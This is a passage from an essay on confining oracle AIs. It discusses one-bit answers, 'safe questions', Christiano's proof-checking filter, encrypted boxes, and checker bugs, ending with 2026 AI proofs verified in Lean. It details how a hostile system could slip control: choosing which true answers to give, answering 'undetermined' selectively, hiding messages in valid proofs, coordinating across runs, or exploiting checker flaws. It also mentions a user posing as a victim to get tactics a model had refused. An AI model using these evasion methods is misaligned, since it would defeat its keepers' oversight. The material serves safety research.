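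How bad this is depends on who designed the two barriers. If the government's engineers designed and checked them, the oracle is as limited as it was with the compounds that chemists had already approved. If the oracle designed them, the government has already received thousands of pages from it, and limiting its last answer to one bit doesn't protect against what those pages contain.

Comparing the system with a coin can also make one bit look safer than it is. Suppose an air force asks an oracle whether a radar signal is a missile attack, and will retaliate if it answers "yes". A coin toss would start a war on half of all false alarms, so a hostile oracle that always answered "yes" would only double that risk. But no air force would decide this way. The natural comparison is with honest officers, who might wrongly answer "yes" to one false alarm in a million. Compared with them, the oracle's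 one-bit answer would make a mistaken war a million times as likely.

The system can influence people more subtly by answering "undetermined". A false "yes" or "no" may be discovered later, but it is very hard to prove that the system could have answered when it said it could not. Suppose a science agency asks an oracle about 40 proposed projects and funds only those the oracle expects to succeed. The oracle answers truthfully for 30 of them and replies "undetermined" for the other ten, all of which would help people test AI systems for hidden goals. The agency doesn't fund those ten, so the oracle has shaped its research without making a false statement about any project. There are about 850 million ways to choose ten projects out of 40, so this pattern would almost never arise by chance. Forty three-way answers carry about 63 bits, which is more than enough for the oracle to produce it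 deliberately.

The agency could require a "yes" or "no" for every project, but then it could not tell when an honest oracle was guessing. Asking for probabilities would solve that problem but take nearly ten bits per project. The agency would probably do better to keep "undetermined" as a third answer and decide in advance that projects given this answer get whatever funding they would otherwise have received. The oracle could then hold a project back only by answering "no", and the agency could check some of those answers by funding a few rejected projects at random.

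## Limits on which questions may be asked

A one-word answer can be harmless or disastrous depending on the question, so keepers can also protect themselves by limiting what they ask. Yampolskiy built his protocol, the middle level of his graded scheme, around "safe questions". A LessWrong thread, *link ai boxing is news somehow*, reproduces his definition of a safe question as one that a human could answer without help from a superintelligence. The keepers also restrict the answers they will accept.

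Yampolskiy gives the example of a scientist with two potential cures for cancer. Each would take about three years to develop and test, and the scientist thinks they are equally likely to work. Starting with the wrong one would still lead to a cure, but three years later, so the scientist asks the AI which to try first.

Yampolskiy calls this question safe for three reasons. Both answers are equally likely to be correct, a human could find the answer without help, and the answer fits in one bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. He compares the AI to a "very lucky multiple choice guesser" that speeds up progress without changing the outcome. As a further precaution, a group of experts could review each question before anyone asks it.

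Because the odds are equal, the scientist never has to trust the AI over the evidence. But two cures that are equally likely to work can differ in how likely they are to do harm, and a hostile AI could pick the more harmful one every time, as with the two flood barriers.

The question is worth asking because the answer makes a large difference to the outcome. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, and those who die during a three-year delay never get the cure.

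### What a correct pick is worth

Suppose that exactly one of n candidates works and that the scientist tests them one at a time, taking three years over each. In a random order, the one that works will be in position (n + 1)/2 on average. Perfect advice moves it to first place, so the average saving in years is

3(n − 1)/2

A bad pick costs much less, provided that the candidates that don't work are merely useless. If the AI deliberately names a failure, the scientist wastes three years on it but then has one fewer candidate to search through. The net loss averages 1.5 years however long the list is. If p is the chance that the AI gives perfect advice, and it otherwise names a failure, following its suggestion pays when

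p · 3(n − 1)/2 > (1 − p) · 3/2

which simplifies to p > 1/n.

| Candidates | Bits in the answer | Average saving from perfect advice | Longest search without advice | Advice pays if the chance that it is good exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 years | 6 years | 50 per cent |
| 16 | 4 | 22.5 years | 48 years | 6.3 per cent |
| 128 | 7 | 190.5 years | 384 years | 0.8 per cent |
| 1,024 | 10 | about 1,535 years | 3,072 years | 0.1 per cent |

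With 1,024 harmless candidates, the scientist should take advice even from a system that is almost certainly hostile. This is a strong argument for asking such questions, but only if every candidate is harmless. A single candidate that could kill many patients would completely change the calculation.

The claim that a human could have found the answer alone also becomes harder to take literally as the list grows. Sotala and Yampolskiy say only that the researcher could "in principle" find the better treatment. A hundred laboratories working in parallel could test 1,024 candidates in 33 years, and the AI's advice would save them about 14 years on average. With a million candidates, the same laboratories might need up to 30,000 years. The AI's answer would then determine whether anyone alive today sees a cure, even though the question still meets Yampolskiy's definition.

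The scientist is protected in the longer search because people supplied the list and will still test whichever candidate the AI names. This protection can work for a million candidates as well as for two, provided people have good reason to think none of the million is dangerous.

### Rules for choosing questions

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed broader rules that favor narrow questions whose answers people can check, understand and reverse. The question of how to time the traffic lights on one road meets all four conditions. A city's engineers can see what the new timings are meant to do, measure the queues for a week and restore the old timings if traffic gets worse. A city that asks which genetically altered mosquito to release against malaria may understand the answer, but it cannot recover the mosquitoes after releasing them.

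They also recommended asking for predictions before plans. If the engineers write three sets of timings and ask how long the queues would be under each, the system doesn't design any of them. It can still influence the choice by exaggerating the queues under one plan, but the engineers can try that plan and compare the result with the prediction. If they ask for the best possible timings, they may never learn what the system left out.

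Finally, they proposed publishing the list of questions in advance and requiring a nine-tenths vote to approve it. In a body of 100 voters, any 11 could block a question, which makes it harder for a small group to use the oracle for its own ends. A fixed list also prevents the system from using one answer to prompt the next question.

Fixing the questions in advance rules out follow-up questions, but a long search can still work without them. To find one battery material among 1,048,576, the keepers can number the materials in binary and ask for each of the 20 digits of the right one's number. No question depends on an earlier answer, so they can publish all 20 beforehand.

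In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a genie under an especially strict limit. It can answer only by pointing to ordinary evidence that would settle the question for any competent person, even one who doesn't trust the genie. Asked where a missing aircraft is, it can give a location where divers can find the wreck. It couldn't answer whether a new drug will harm patients in 30 years if no convincing evidence exists yet.

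Even this genie might be able to choose between true answers. If someone asks whether any government minister has taken a bribe, and five have, the genie can decide which one to expose. The evidence would be genuine and the accusation true, but the genie would have chosen whose career to end. The questioner could remove that choice by asking about every minister.

### Judging a question before seeing the answer

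A participant in the LessWrong thread doubted that anyone could construct a safe question about anything non-trivial if the question must have two equally likely answers that people could work out for themselves. The equal-odds requirement is the easiest to relax. If the scientist thinks one cure has a 60 per cent chance of working and the other 40, trying the likelier one first wastes 1.2 years on average. Perfect advice would save that time, which is nearly as much as it would save at even odds. But the scientist would sometimes have to follow the AI's advice against the evidence and try the less likely cure first.

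The other requirements exclude more questions. A government that wants to prevent a war may have no list of adequate plans to choose from. Even if it has two, it cannot try one, see war break out, and then go back and try the other. For many of the questions people would most like to ask a superintelligence, they similarly lack good options or cannot test the ones they have.

Expert review doesn't fully solve the problem either. To approve a question, the experts have to judge what would happen after each permitted answer, and they may want the AI's help because they can't predict that. They can examine two candidate cures thoroughly, but an expert who spent one working day on each of 1,024 would need about four years and could still miss a danger that no current test detects.

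The same participant also asked what would stop a determined superintelligence from making people want to relax the rules "bit by bit". As with the wider levels of communication, the benefits are themselves a temptation to do so. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates and more than doubles the average saving, which rises from 1.5 years with two candidates to 4.5 with four and 10.5 with eight.

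A good record may reveal little about the system's motives. A system that was guessing between two cures each time would have one chance in 1,024 of picking the right one ten times in a row, so a run like that is good evidence of ability. But a hostile system might also pick correctly, in the hope of being asked broader questions. Sotala and Yampolskiy also warn that research teams may think they have done their duty once they are running basic confinement procedures.

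An AI's success can also make its answers harder to refuse. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe APACHE, an expert system that advises doctors. As the medical profession comes to trust such a system, following its recommendations may become normal practice, and individual doctors may find them hard to challenge. Officials already follow procedures to avoid blame. A scientist who ignored the AI and lost three years would have to explain that decision, while one who followed it could blame the AI. The scientist is free to choose either cure but has a strong personal reason to choose the one the AI recommends.

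These objections show that safe questions cannot give people everything they want from a superintelligence, and that keepers need some way to resist relaxing the rules. The restricted system is still useful where people have many candidates and too little time to test them, because a good pick can save years of work. Keepers could require the same nine-tenths vote for any change to the rules, so that one successful project would not be enough to loosen them.

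### A prize for safe and useful questions

In 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 on LessWrong for questions that would get useful information out of an oracle without increasing risk (*Contest*, Armstrong, 2019). The prizes were $350 for the best question for each of two designs, the low-bandwidth oracle and the counterfactual oracle, and $300 for other interesting ideas. A counterfactual oracle earns its reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it predicts what would have happened without that answer. Armstrong acknowledged that both designs restrict users, who can't ask whatever they like or hold a long discussion to clarify what they mean.

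*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (Armstrong, 2020) announced that two entrants would share the low-bandwidth prize. One of them, William_S, suggested using an oracle to criticise a plan for building a safe AI. People would write a list of possible criticisms and questions, and the oracle would choose the one most worth pursuing. They would then compare its choice with another picked at random and reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's method for choosing research projects.

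This is close to Yampolskiy's idea, because people write the options and do all the thinking themselves. The random comparison also gives some protection against a hostile oracle. If one criticism out of 100 would expose a fatal flaw, the oracle could avoid naming it, but people would still have about a 1 per cent chance of picking it at random.

Wei Dai, the other winner, proposed asking the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime being committed or planned. The oracle would name a location on Earth and a place to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. Investigators would search that place, and go further only if they found enough evidence. Wei Dai described the result as a "minimally intrusive police state".

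An oracle that could name any ten-metre square of land and one of 16 places to look within it would give short answers, but it would be choosing from about 24 trillion of them, or 44 bits. With that many possible answers, the limit on how much a system can multiply a one-in-a-billion risk no longer gives any protection. An oracle could also expose one real conspiracy to keep the police away from another.

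Another entry had an even longer answer. Its question for the low-bandwidth oracle was which neighbourhoods to evacuate before the next natural disasters, and the answer could be any combination of them. With 1,000 neighbourhoods, the answer is 1,000 bits long. People can easily ask such a question without noticing how much choice they have given the system.

Wei Dai also won the prize for the counterfactual oracle. One of Wei Dai's entries asked it to predict the best posts that would appear on an AI safety research forum over some future period. Armstrong thought the most promising counterfactual entries used the oracle to report what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. This standard is stricter than Yampolskiy's, which requires only that people could have found the answer. It also limits the benefit, because an oracle that predicts a year of human research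 saves at most a year, whereas one that picks from a long list of cures might save centuries.

Even work that people would have published themselves might be unsafe to read. One commenter asked what would happen if another AI would have written some of the posts to manipulate their readers. Wei Dai suggested predicting posts on a private forum instead.

A participant called cousin_it won $150, the largest of the smaller prizes, for finding a more general form of this problem. Suppose people ask an oracle to predict the message they would send themselves from a week in the future. In that future, they might ask a second oracle about the following week and include its prediction in the message. A chain of such predictions could carry back a message from a hostile AI built decades later. The discussion produced a partial remedy, in which people would respond to any unread answer by not using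 oracles until the period it was predicting had ended. This would break the chain, but a hostile AI that appeared within that period could still write the message.

### When a true answer helps the wrong person

Another contest entry proposed asking an oracle to find the most serious bug in a piece of software. Experts could check the answer quickly, and a false one could at worst waste their time. But according to the entry, the information would be useful for either attack or defence. A company could use a true answer to repair its program, but a criminal who read it first could use it to break in.

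*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that owners could misuse an oracle, as Karnofsky and Wilson feared, and that some answers might be dangerous in themselves. Suppose a regulator asks an oracle which of 50 banks is closest to failing. If the answer stays private, the regulator can arrange a rescue, but if depositors see it, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The safety of even a narrow question with only 50 possible answers can therefore depend on who sees the answer.

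*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) studies this problem with a helpful AI. It begins with a request to Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, which the model refused. When the user instead claimed to fear such treatment and asked what to watch for, the model listed tactics. Restricting how questions are worded gives little protection if someone with bad intentions can get the same information by posing as the victim.

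Their main theorem concerns a defender and an attacker with exactly opposite interests, who both see the AI's advice. For example, suppose a firm can guard one of two warehouses each night, and a thief can visit one. An unguarded visit costs the firm $3,000 at the large warehouse and $1,000 at the small one, while a guarded visit costs nothing. The firm should guard the large warehouse on three nights out of four, chosen at random. Its average loss is then $750 a night, whichever warehouse the thief visits.

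A thief who reads this advice can solve a simple equation to find the best reply, which is to visit the large warehouse one night in four. That guarantees the thief $750 a night on average, whatever the firm does. With two warehouses, either side could work this out unaided, but with thousands of options, finding the best strategy from scratch can be much harder. Mattsson and colleagues prove that, in almost all games of this kind, an attacker who knows the defender's best strategy can find their own by solving a set of linear equations.

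So public advice cannot always give the defender enough information to play perfectly without also giving the attacker enough. The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve those equations and anything the defender can solve, and that the AI can't tell the attacker from the defender.

The advice can leave the defender better or worse off, depending on what both sides did before. If the firm used to guard the large warehouse every night, a thief who noticed could take $1,000 a night from the small one, so the advice saves the firm $250 a night. But if the thief had been visiting the large warehouse every night, the firm was losing nothing, and it loses $750 a night once both sides follow the advice.

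Sometimes an AI can help the defender by answering only some questions. Mattsson and colleagues construct a game with four equally likely situations. In two of them, knowing the situation helps only the defender, and in the other two it helps only the attacker. Both sides get an average payoff of 0.5 whether the AI reveals everything or nothing. If it reveals the situation only when that helps the defender, the defender's average rises to 0.75. This supports limiting which questions people may ask, although finding the best policy can be computationally intractable even for simple security games.

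The keepers of a confined AI have an advantage over a company that runs a public chatbot, because they can control who reads the answers. In another of the paper's games, two players, one of them the defender, search for a treasure in one of two places and split it evenly if both find it. Telling both players where it is gives each an average share of 0.5, but telling only the defender raises the defender's average share to 0.75.

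For public systems, Mattsson and colleagues suggest vetting users, as AI companies already do when they first release some of their most advanced models. They also consider having the AI ask follow-up questions that a genuine victim could answer more easily than an attacker could, though an attacker could invent a convincing history. The AI could also give deliberately imprecise advice, but customers may prefer a competitor that gives the full answer.

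It also helps to settle the list of questions in advance, because an AI that does its best to help in every case can still leave its user worse off on average. Mattsson and colleagues describe a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who doesn't know which. Without an AI, the attacker makes a minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2. If the defender's AI can publish proof of strength, it will do so whenever the defender is strong, and the attacker will stay away, giving the defender a payoff of 3. But if no proof appears, the attacker will conclude that the defender is weak and launch a major attack, giving the defender a payoff of −10. The defender's average payoff therefore falls from 2 to −3.5.

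The defender could avoid this by committing never to ask the AI for such a proof, since the attacker would then learn nothing from its absence. Publishing a list of permitted questions that leaves this one out would work, as long as the attacker believes the keepers will follow it.

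## Passing only answers that a program has checked

Keepers don't have to judge an answer themselves if a program can check it. This works best in mathematics. Every step of a formal proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a fairly simple program can check the proof even when no human could have found it.

Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, from December 2010, described how keepers might get work out of a hostile system by using a program to check its answers. Christiano, who later became a well-known AI alignment researcher, pictured the system as a genie in a bottle. The genie is far more intelligent than all human scientists together and wants to destroy civilisation, but it can speak only through a filter that its owner controls.

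A genie like this could stay silent, so the owner needs something to bargain with. Christiano supposed that the owner can either destroy the genie or release it into another world, from which it can't affect ours, and that the genie wants release more than anything else, including harming us. The owner can also summon a new genie for every question. In computing terms, each genie is a new run of a program whose strongest preference is that somebody presses its reward button before its punishment button.

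The simplest filter, which would pass on any valid proof and block everything else, would still let the genie choose among many proofs of the same theorem. The genie can add unnecessary steps, reorder steps or write a threat in the variable names without making the proof invalid. Christiano worried that a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis might carry a message that tricked its readers into giving the genie more influence.

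His second filter withholds the proof and reports only whether it received a valid one. It always reports after exactly ten minutes, so the genie can't send information through the timing of the report. The owner gets one bit, and the genie can't obtain a "yes" without supplying a valid proof.

### Rebuilding a proof from yes and no

From one bit, the owner can learn that a proof exists, but not what it is. Christiano proposed using a series of genies to find the proof's length and then its symbols. The first genie has to give the filter a valid proof one symbol long, the second a proof two symbols long, and so on until one succeeds. The next genies have to supply a proof of that length that starts with a given symbol, 0 or 1, and later ones a proof that starts with the symbols already found plus one more. After each reply, the owner releases the genie if it succeeded and destroys it if it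 failed.

Suppose that the answer is a string of binary digits and only four strings pass the check: 010, 011, 101 and 110. A system that could send any of them would have two bits of free choice, and a hostile one might send 110. Under Christiano's procedure, the first two genies fail because no valid string has one or two digits, and the third finds one with three digits. The fourth finds a valid string beginning with 0. The fifth can't find one beginning with 00, so the second digit must be 1. The sixth finds 010, so the search takes six questions, two for each digit.

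The result is the shortest valid string and, among strings of that length, the first in order. None of the genies selected it. jimrandomh, who defended the scheme in the comments, explained that the filter already blocks false answers, so the danger was a correct answer that the genie had chosen for its other effects. The procedure was meant to prevent this by "taking away all degrees of freedom besides correctness".

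Christiano cautioned that people may still be in trouble if a typical solution is harmful. If almost every cure for cancer would also wipe out humanity, preventing the genie from choosing which one they receive does not help. A random choice protects people well when five of a thousand drug designs are harmful, as in the earlier example. If 900 of them were harmful, it would pick a harmful one 90 per cent of the time.

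### Eighty questions for a trillion symbols

At two questions per digit, a proof of ten million digits would need about 20 million questions, which would take 380 years at ten minutes each. Christiano therefore outlined a faster version that would recover a trillion-digit proof with about 80 questions.

The owner uses half of those questions to find the proof's length. The owner first asks for a proof of at most half a trillion digits, and each reply halves the range of possible lengths. Forty halvings are enough, because 2^40 is slightly more than a trillion.

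There may still be an enormous number of valid proofs of that length, so the owner adds random constraints that each rule out about half of all possible proofs. If N proofs are valid and the owner adds k constraints, about N/2^k will remain. The owner doesn't know N, but it can't be larger than 2 to the power of a trillion, so the right number of constraints is between zero and a trillion. The owner can find that number with another 40 questions.

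For the four strings, the owner might toss coins to decide which digits each constraint applies to. If the first constraint is that the first and third digits must add up to an even number, 010 and 101 remain. If the second is that the middle digit must be 0, only 101 remains. A third constraint would have a 50% chance of removing 101 as well, so the owner stops at two.

The filter can then let the last genie's whole answer through, because only one string will pass. In practice, one or two strings may remain, but Christiano thought careful design could make the chance of an error negligible. This method delivers a random valid proof instead of the first in order, which serves the same purpose. At ten minutes a question, 80 questions take a little over 13 hours.

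### A "no" that nobody can check

Although the filter can verify every "yes", it can't verify a "no", because a genie that withholds a proof produces the same report as one that has none. As a commenter called apophenia pointed out, this lets the genie choose some of the bits it sends.

With the four strings, two false replies can deliver 110. The fourth genie withholds the strings it knows that begin with 0, so the owner concludes that the first digit is 1. The fifth withholds 101, so the owner concludes that the second digit is also 1. The sixth then supplies 110. Honest replies deliver 010, and one false reply can deliver either 011 or 101. A group of genies willing to lie can therefore deliver any of the four strings, which gives them back the full two bits.

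Oscar_Cunningham suggested closing this gap by requiring the genie to prove that its solution was the shortest. Christiano doubted that a genie could do so. He wrote that a hundred smart people might prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but he very much doubted that they could prove that their proof was the shortest. A program could check this by testing every shorter string, but the number of strings doubles with each extra bit, so this soon becomes impossible.

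Christiano relied on the punishment instead. The owner destroys every genie that fails, even one asked for something impossible, such as a one-digit proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A genie that withholds a proof therefore gives up what it values most, and others get the benefit.

The slow search offers some extra protection here. If the genies want to deliver a proof a thousand digits longer than the shortest, a thousand of them must accept destruction to get past the shorter lengths. In the fast search, a handful might be enough, because withholding one proof can move the result by half the remaining range.

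### Separate runs with a common plan

Yudkowsky objected that the genies could cooperate without any contact. Each can work out that the others are in a similar position and will reason as it does, so they can all settle on the same obvious plan. jsteinhardt described one such plan, in which every genie acts as though the only proofs that exist are those containing some harmful message. The apparently neutral search would then deliver the first such proof.

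Christiano replied that he didn't mind if the genies talked to one another freely, because none of them could offer another anything that would make up for being destroyed. jimrandomh agreed. If each genie ranks avoiding punishment above everything else, each would rather they all hand over their proofs than all withhold them, so they have nothing to bargain over.

The critics did not accept that a real system would have such preferences. Vladimir Nesov argued that talk of genies "saving themselves" was misleading, because a system pursues whatever its goals favour. If control of the world would serve those goals at all, separate runs will coordinate to get it. nshepperd gave an example with genies that want to make paperclips, staples, buckets and spoons. They could help to free a new AI that would make some of each. Each genie would get less than if it ruled alone, but possibly enough to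 outweigh its punishment.

Christiano granted that nshepperd's plan would defeat the scheme if it were possible. The scheme required a system that valued the owner's generosity now more than world domination later, such as one that only wants to make its first paperclip as soon as possible. jimrandomh thought the argument followed from its assumptions, but that they were very unlikely to hold. For instance, a genie that took over the universe might find a way to undo its punishment afterwards.

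cousin_it raised a stranger possibility. A system that considers a very wide range of hypotheses about the world outside its box might work out that other confined AIs probably exist, and conspire with them. Roughly two years later, Wei Dai suggested that each genie might commit to cooperating before it had found a proof, when it did not yet know whether it would be one of the winners or one of the losers.

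The timing of the commitment matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a plan needs four of 80 genies to sacrifice themselves, and each genie values avoiding destruction at 100 and the plan's success at 10. A genie that already knows it is one of the four would refuse, because it would lose 100 to gain 10. Before it knows which question it will get, it has a one in 20 chance of being sacrificed, so it would accept an expected loss of 5 to gain 10. The plan fails only if the genies can't bind themselves in advance, or if they care so much about avoiding destruction that even a small chance of it outweighs everything else.

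Christiano later accepted the objection. In a note added to *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, he compared his argument to the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where a highly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave behind a second box containing a thousand. Taking both seems to guarantee an extra thousand dollars, because the money is already in place, but players who leave the thousand behind end up richer. Christiano thought it was a mistake to say that a rational AI would always take both boxes, and his claim that a genie would never make a sacrifice for the other genies rested on similar reasoning.

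He also saw that nobody could prove what a rational system would do here. For example, it might refuse its reward because it suspected that it was in a simulation and that the real reward depended on refusing. A second note reads, "This scheme doesn't work at all."

Part of the idea survives his withdrawal. jsteinhardt suggested asking only questions with a single correct answer, such as what the prime factors of a number are, so that the runs can coordinate only on whether to answer. When many answers are valid, the scheme's safety depends on the system's preferences, and the filter was supposed to remove that dependence. Counting bits doesn't show that the scheme is safe either. If every reply is a free choice, 80 replies carry 80 bits, far more than the 30 or so that could turn a one-in-a-billion disaster into a certainty.

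### A box made of encryption

The filter assumes that the AI can't escape its confinement in some other way. Christiano's previous post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), proposes confining the AI with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program while both the program and its data stay encrypted. Craig Gentry had recently shown how to do this, assuming that a certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve.

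The keepers would encrypt the AI, run it and then delete it, leaving only its encrypted output. A test, also running under encryption, would examine that output, and the keepers would decrypt only a single bit showing whether the output had passed. The AI could not affect the outside world in any way a computer could detect without breaking the encryption. Christiano acknowledged that known methods for running programs under encryption were very inefficient. He also warned that computations using the secret key might give off radiation from which a very capable AI could recover the key.

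Christiano originally wanted the test to recognise a safe AI. The keepers would ask the encrypted system to design one, and they would run the design only if it passed. Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that people would ever be able to verify the goals of a mind designed by a hostile superintelligence but still be unable to build a safe one themselves. Christiano answered that the box would work with any test, and that keepers could use it for problems with a unique, checkable answer. If a problem has several solutions, he noted, the AI can still influence people by choosing among them.

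Another participant suggested having the AI write a textbook on how to build a safe system, so that people could learn the theory and do the work themselves. Christiano was very afraid of giving a system such a powerful channel. No program can tell whether a textbook is subtly misleading, and its readers would be studying it because they did not know the subject.

Christiano later thought his post on the box had "held up surprisingly well", unlike the one on the filter. LessWrong members were still posting proposed improvements to the box in July 2026.

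### Flaws in the checker

RolfAndreassen suspected that Christiano's filter only moved the difficulty, because a genie might be able to manipulate a program that could recognise a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. jimrandomh replied that proof checkers were simple programs and that some already had no bugs to exploit. jsteinhardt first guessed that good software has one error per million lines, then corrected this to one per 10,000 after seeing some evidence. At that rate, a checker of 5,000 lines would have about a 40 per cent chance of containing an error, though not every error would let a false proof through.

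By 2026, the earlier confidence in existing checkers looked premature. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the recent history of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean relies on a small trusted program called the kernel, and for many years people found very few bugs that could let a false proof pass. Then AI models became very good at finding bugs, and bug discoveries briefly spiked in the kernel, other Lean checkers and similar systems.

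Some people began to worry that an AI told to prove a theorem might find such a bug and exploit it instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an AI do this without being explicitly asked to. But a checker that catches honest mistakes may not stop a deliberate attack, and Christiano's genie would look for a way to attack it.

Lean's developers responded partly by encouraging people to write more checkers, reasoning that different programs are unlikely to have the same bug. Breitner counted 36. He also created one, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. A checker with such a proof is much closer to what the filter needs. Anyone using an AI to write a checker has an extra reason to want this proof, since the AI could otherwise leave a flaw in the checker and exploit it. Breitner had Claude work on an abandoned forerunner of con-leche.

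### The proofs of 2026

Christiano's main example came true on 20 November 2026, when Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean than people have ever written. Alpöge guided Claude through repeated attempts over several months.

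The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof a day later. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same raw proof.
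3. The code proves that exact statement. Two separate tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several independent checkers accepted it, including con-leche.

The checkers ran on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. This is a sensible precaution against a hostile author, and the owner in Christiano's scenario would need it too.

The procedure is more like his first filter, which passes any valid proof, than his second, because nobody tried to make Claude produce the shortest proof or a random one. If Claude could have written one line in every thousand in two equally valid ways, it had 17,000 bits of free choice, enough to encode several pages of English. The checkers would have accepted every version. There is no sign that the proof contains a hidden message, but the certificate covers only whether the theorem is true, and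 few people will read 17 million lines.

The Riemann hypothesis was one of many results. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down. Lean certified the proof, and *Scientific American* wrote that this all but guarantees it is correct. On 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems, then withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

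Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, and that the three OpenAI withdrew had none. But including code doesn't guarantee that a program has checked the main claim. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted Xena's finding that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary of the conjecture.

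OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Xena's impression was that the company had published before some of it was finished. Still, a hostile system could exploit the same gap deliberately. If its keepers ask for a proof of one theorem but check a proof of a slightly different one, the result will be reliable but won't show that the theorem they asked for has been proved. Preventing this takes a person who understands both the mathematics and the formal language, as the experts who examined Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis did.

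According to Anthropic, Claude had already found a smaller result in August, as a by-product of a request to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, which it could not yet do. Claude volunteered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. A Lean version passed comparator, one of the two tools that people later used to confirm that Alpöge's code proved the right statement.

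These results counter a common complaint about confinement, that a channel narrow enough to be safe can't carry anything useful. Proofs of famous theorems are very valuable to mathematicians, and a program can check them all. But none of these companies used a one-bit filter, so the results are evidence of what a checked channel can deliver but don't show how much of that value would remain under Christiano's restrictions.

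### Readers who want an explanation

Knowing only that a theorem is true may be of little use. In the 2010 discussion, wedrifid asked what mathematicians could do with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they couldn't do by assuming it. orthonormal answered that a proof usually requires ideas that apply beyond the theorem, as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did. A filter that reports only "yes" would withhold those ideas.

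The proof of 2026 has the same limitation even though all of it is public. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Torres (2026) collected other reactions in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Aaronson expected the proof to stand, but thought that it would not satisfy mathematicians and that extracting its ideas would take years. Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

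According to a comment that theHigherGeometer passed on, most of OpenAI's October papers, perhaps all, were also hard to read, even for experts. One reader asked Claude for a better version of a paper and received one. This is a natural thing to do, but it brings free choice back, because the reader learns from an explanation that another system wrote and no program has checked, even though the checker has approved the proof.

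An explanation can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose a proof uses ten techniques, one of which would also help people build more powerful AI. A system with the goal of making AI more powerful could focus its explanation on that technique and mention the other nine only in passing. Some researchers looking for their next project would then take up that technique because the explanation made it look the most promising.

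In publishing, checking a result is becoming separate from explaining it. *Computational Complexity* (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, observed in September that researchers were using the proof checker Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way people can follow. To keep explanation part of publication, conferences and journals could require each submission to include a video of an author explaining the work.

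At least one person would then have to understand the argument well enough to present it. This would give readers some protection from a misleading account, since a person who understands a proof can notice what an explanation leaves out. But someone who learned the proof from an AI's explanation might repeat that explanation's emphasis, so keepers would do better to have mathematicians study the checked proof directly. Anthropic did something similar with Claude's August result, when two of its mathematicians examined the work to understand it while a colleague worked with Claude on the Lean version. Studying the proof directly is practical for a short argument, but not for one that fills 17 million lines.

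### Subjects without a checker

Outside mathematics, a program can usually check only part of what people care about.

| Request | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a theorem | Whether every step is valid | Whether the formal statement is the one they meant |
| Computer program | Whether it meets a written specification | Whether the specification covers everything they need |
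| Theory of physics | Whether it fits recorded data | Whether it will fit new experiments |
| Drug | Whether a simulated molecule blocks an enzyme | What it will do to patients over ten years |
| Economic policy | Whether the budget adds up | How people and firms will respond |
| Trustworthy AI | Whether it passes a set of tests | Whether it will behave well when the tests are over |

Software comes closest to mathematics, because programmers can prove that a program meets its specification, though they rarely do so for large commercial systems. One participant in the 2010 discussion blamed people who were unwilling or unable to state their requirements precisely. Christiano thought the task was harder than that, and that no mathematician or computer scientist had yet managed it. A hostile system could exploit anything the specification left out.

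One of Christiano's examples was physics, where a filter could test whether a theory accounts for puzzling observations. But a theory precise enough for a computer to test may be a program, and he warned that a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. The filter would have to run the program to check its predictions. A proof is safer in this respect because a checker can treat it as data, without running it.

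A program cannot check what matters most about a drug or an economic policy. A laboratory could build a filter that passes only molecules predicted to block an enzyme, then use random constraints to pick one. This would stop the system from choosing the molecule with the worst long-term effects, provided that its separate runs did not coordinate. But nobody would know how many of the passing molecules were dangerous, so the laboratory would still have to test the chosen one on patients.

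## Removing the system's reason to influence its readers

A low-bandwidth oracle can have any goal, because its operators limit what it can do by restricting it to a short list of answers. The designs in this section allow high-bandwidth answers and try to make the fourth premise false, so that the system has no stake in what its readers do. Yudkowsky argued that an oracle needs some goal to find good answers. Designers therefore try to give it a goal that influencing people doesn't serve, or to train it without preferences about the world.

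### Resetting after every answer

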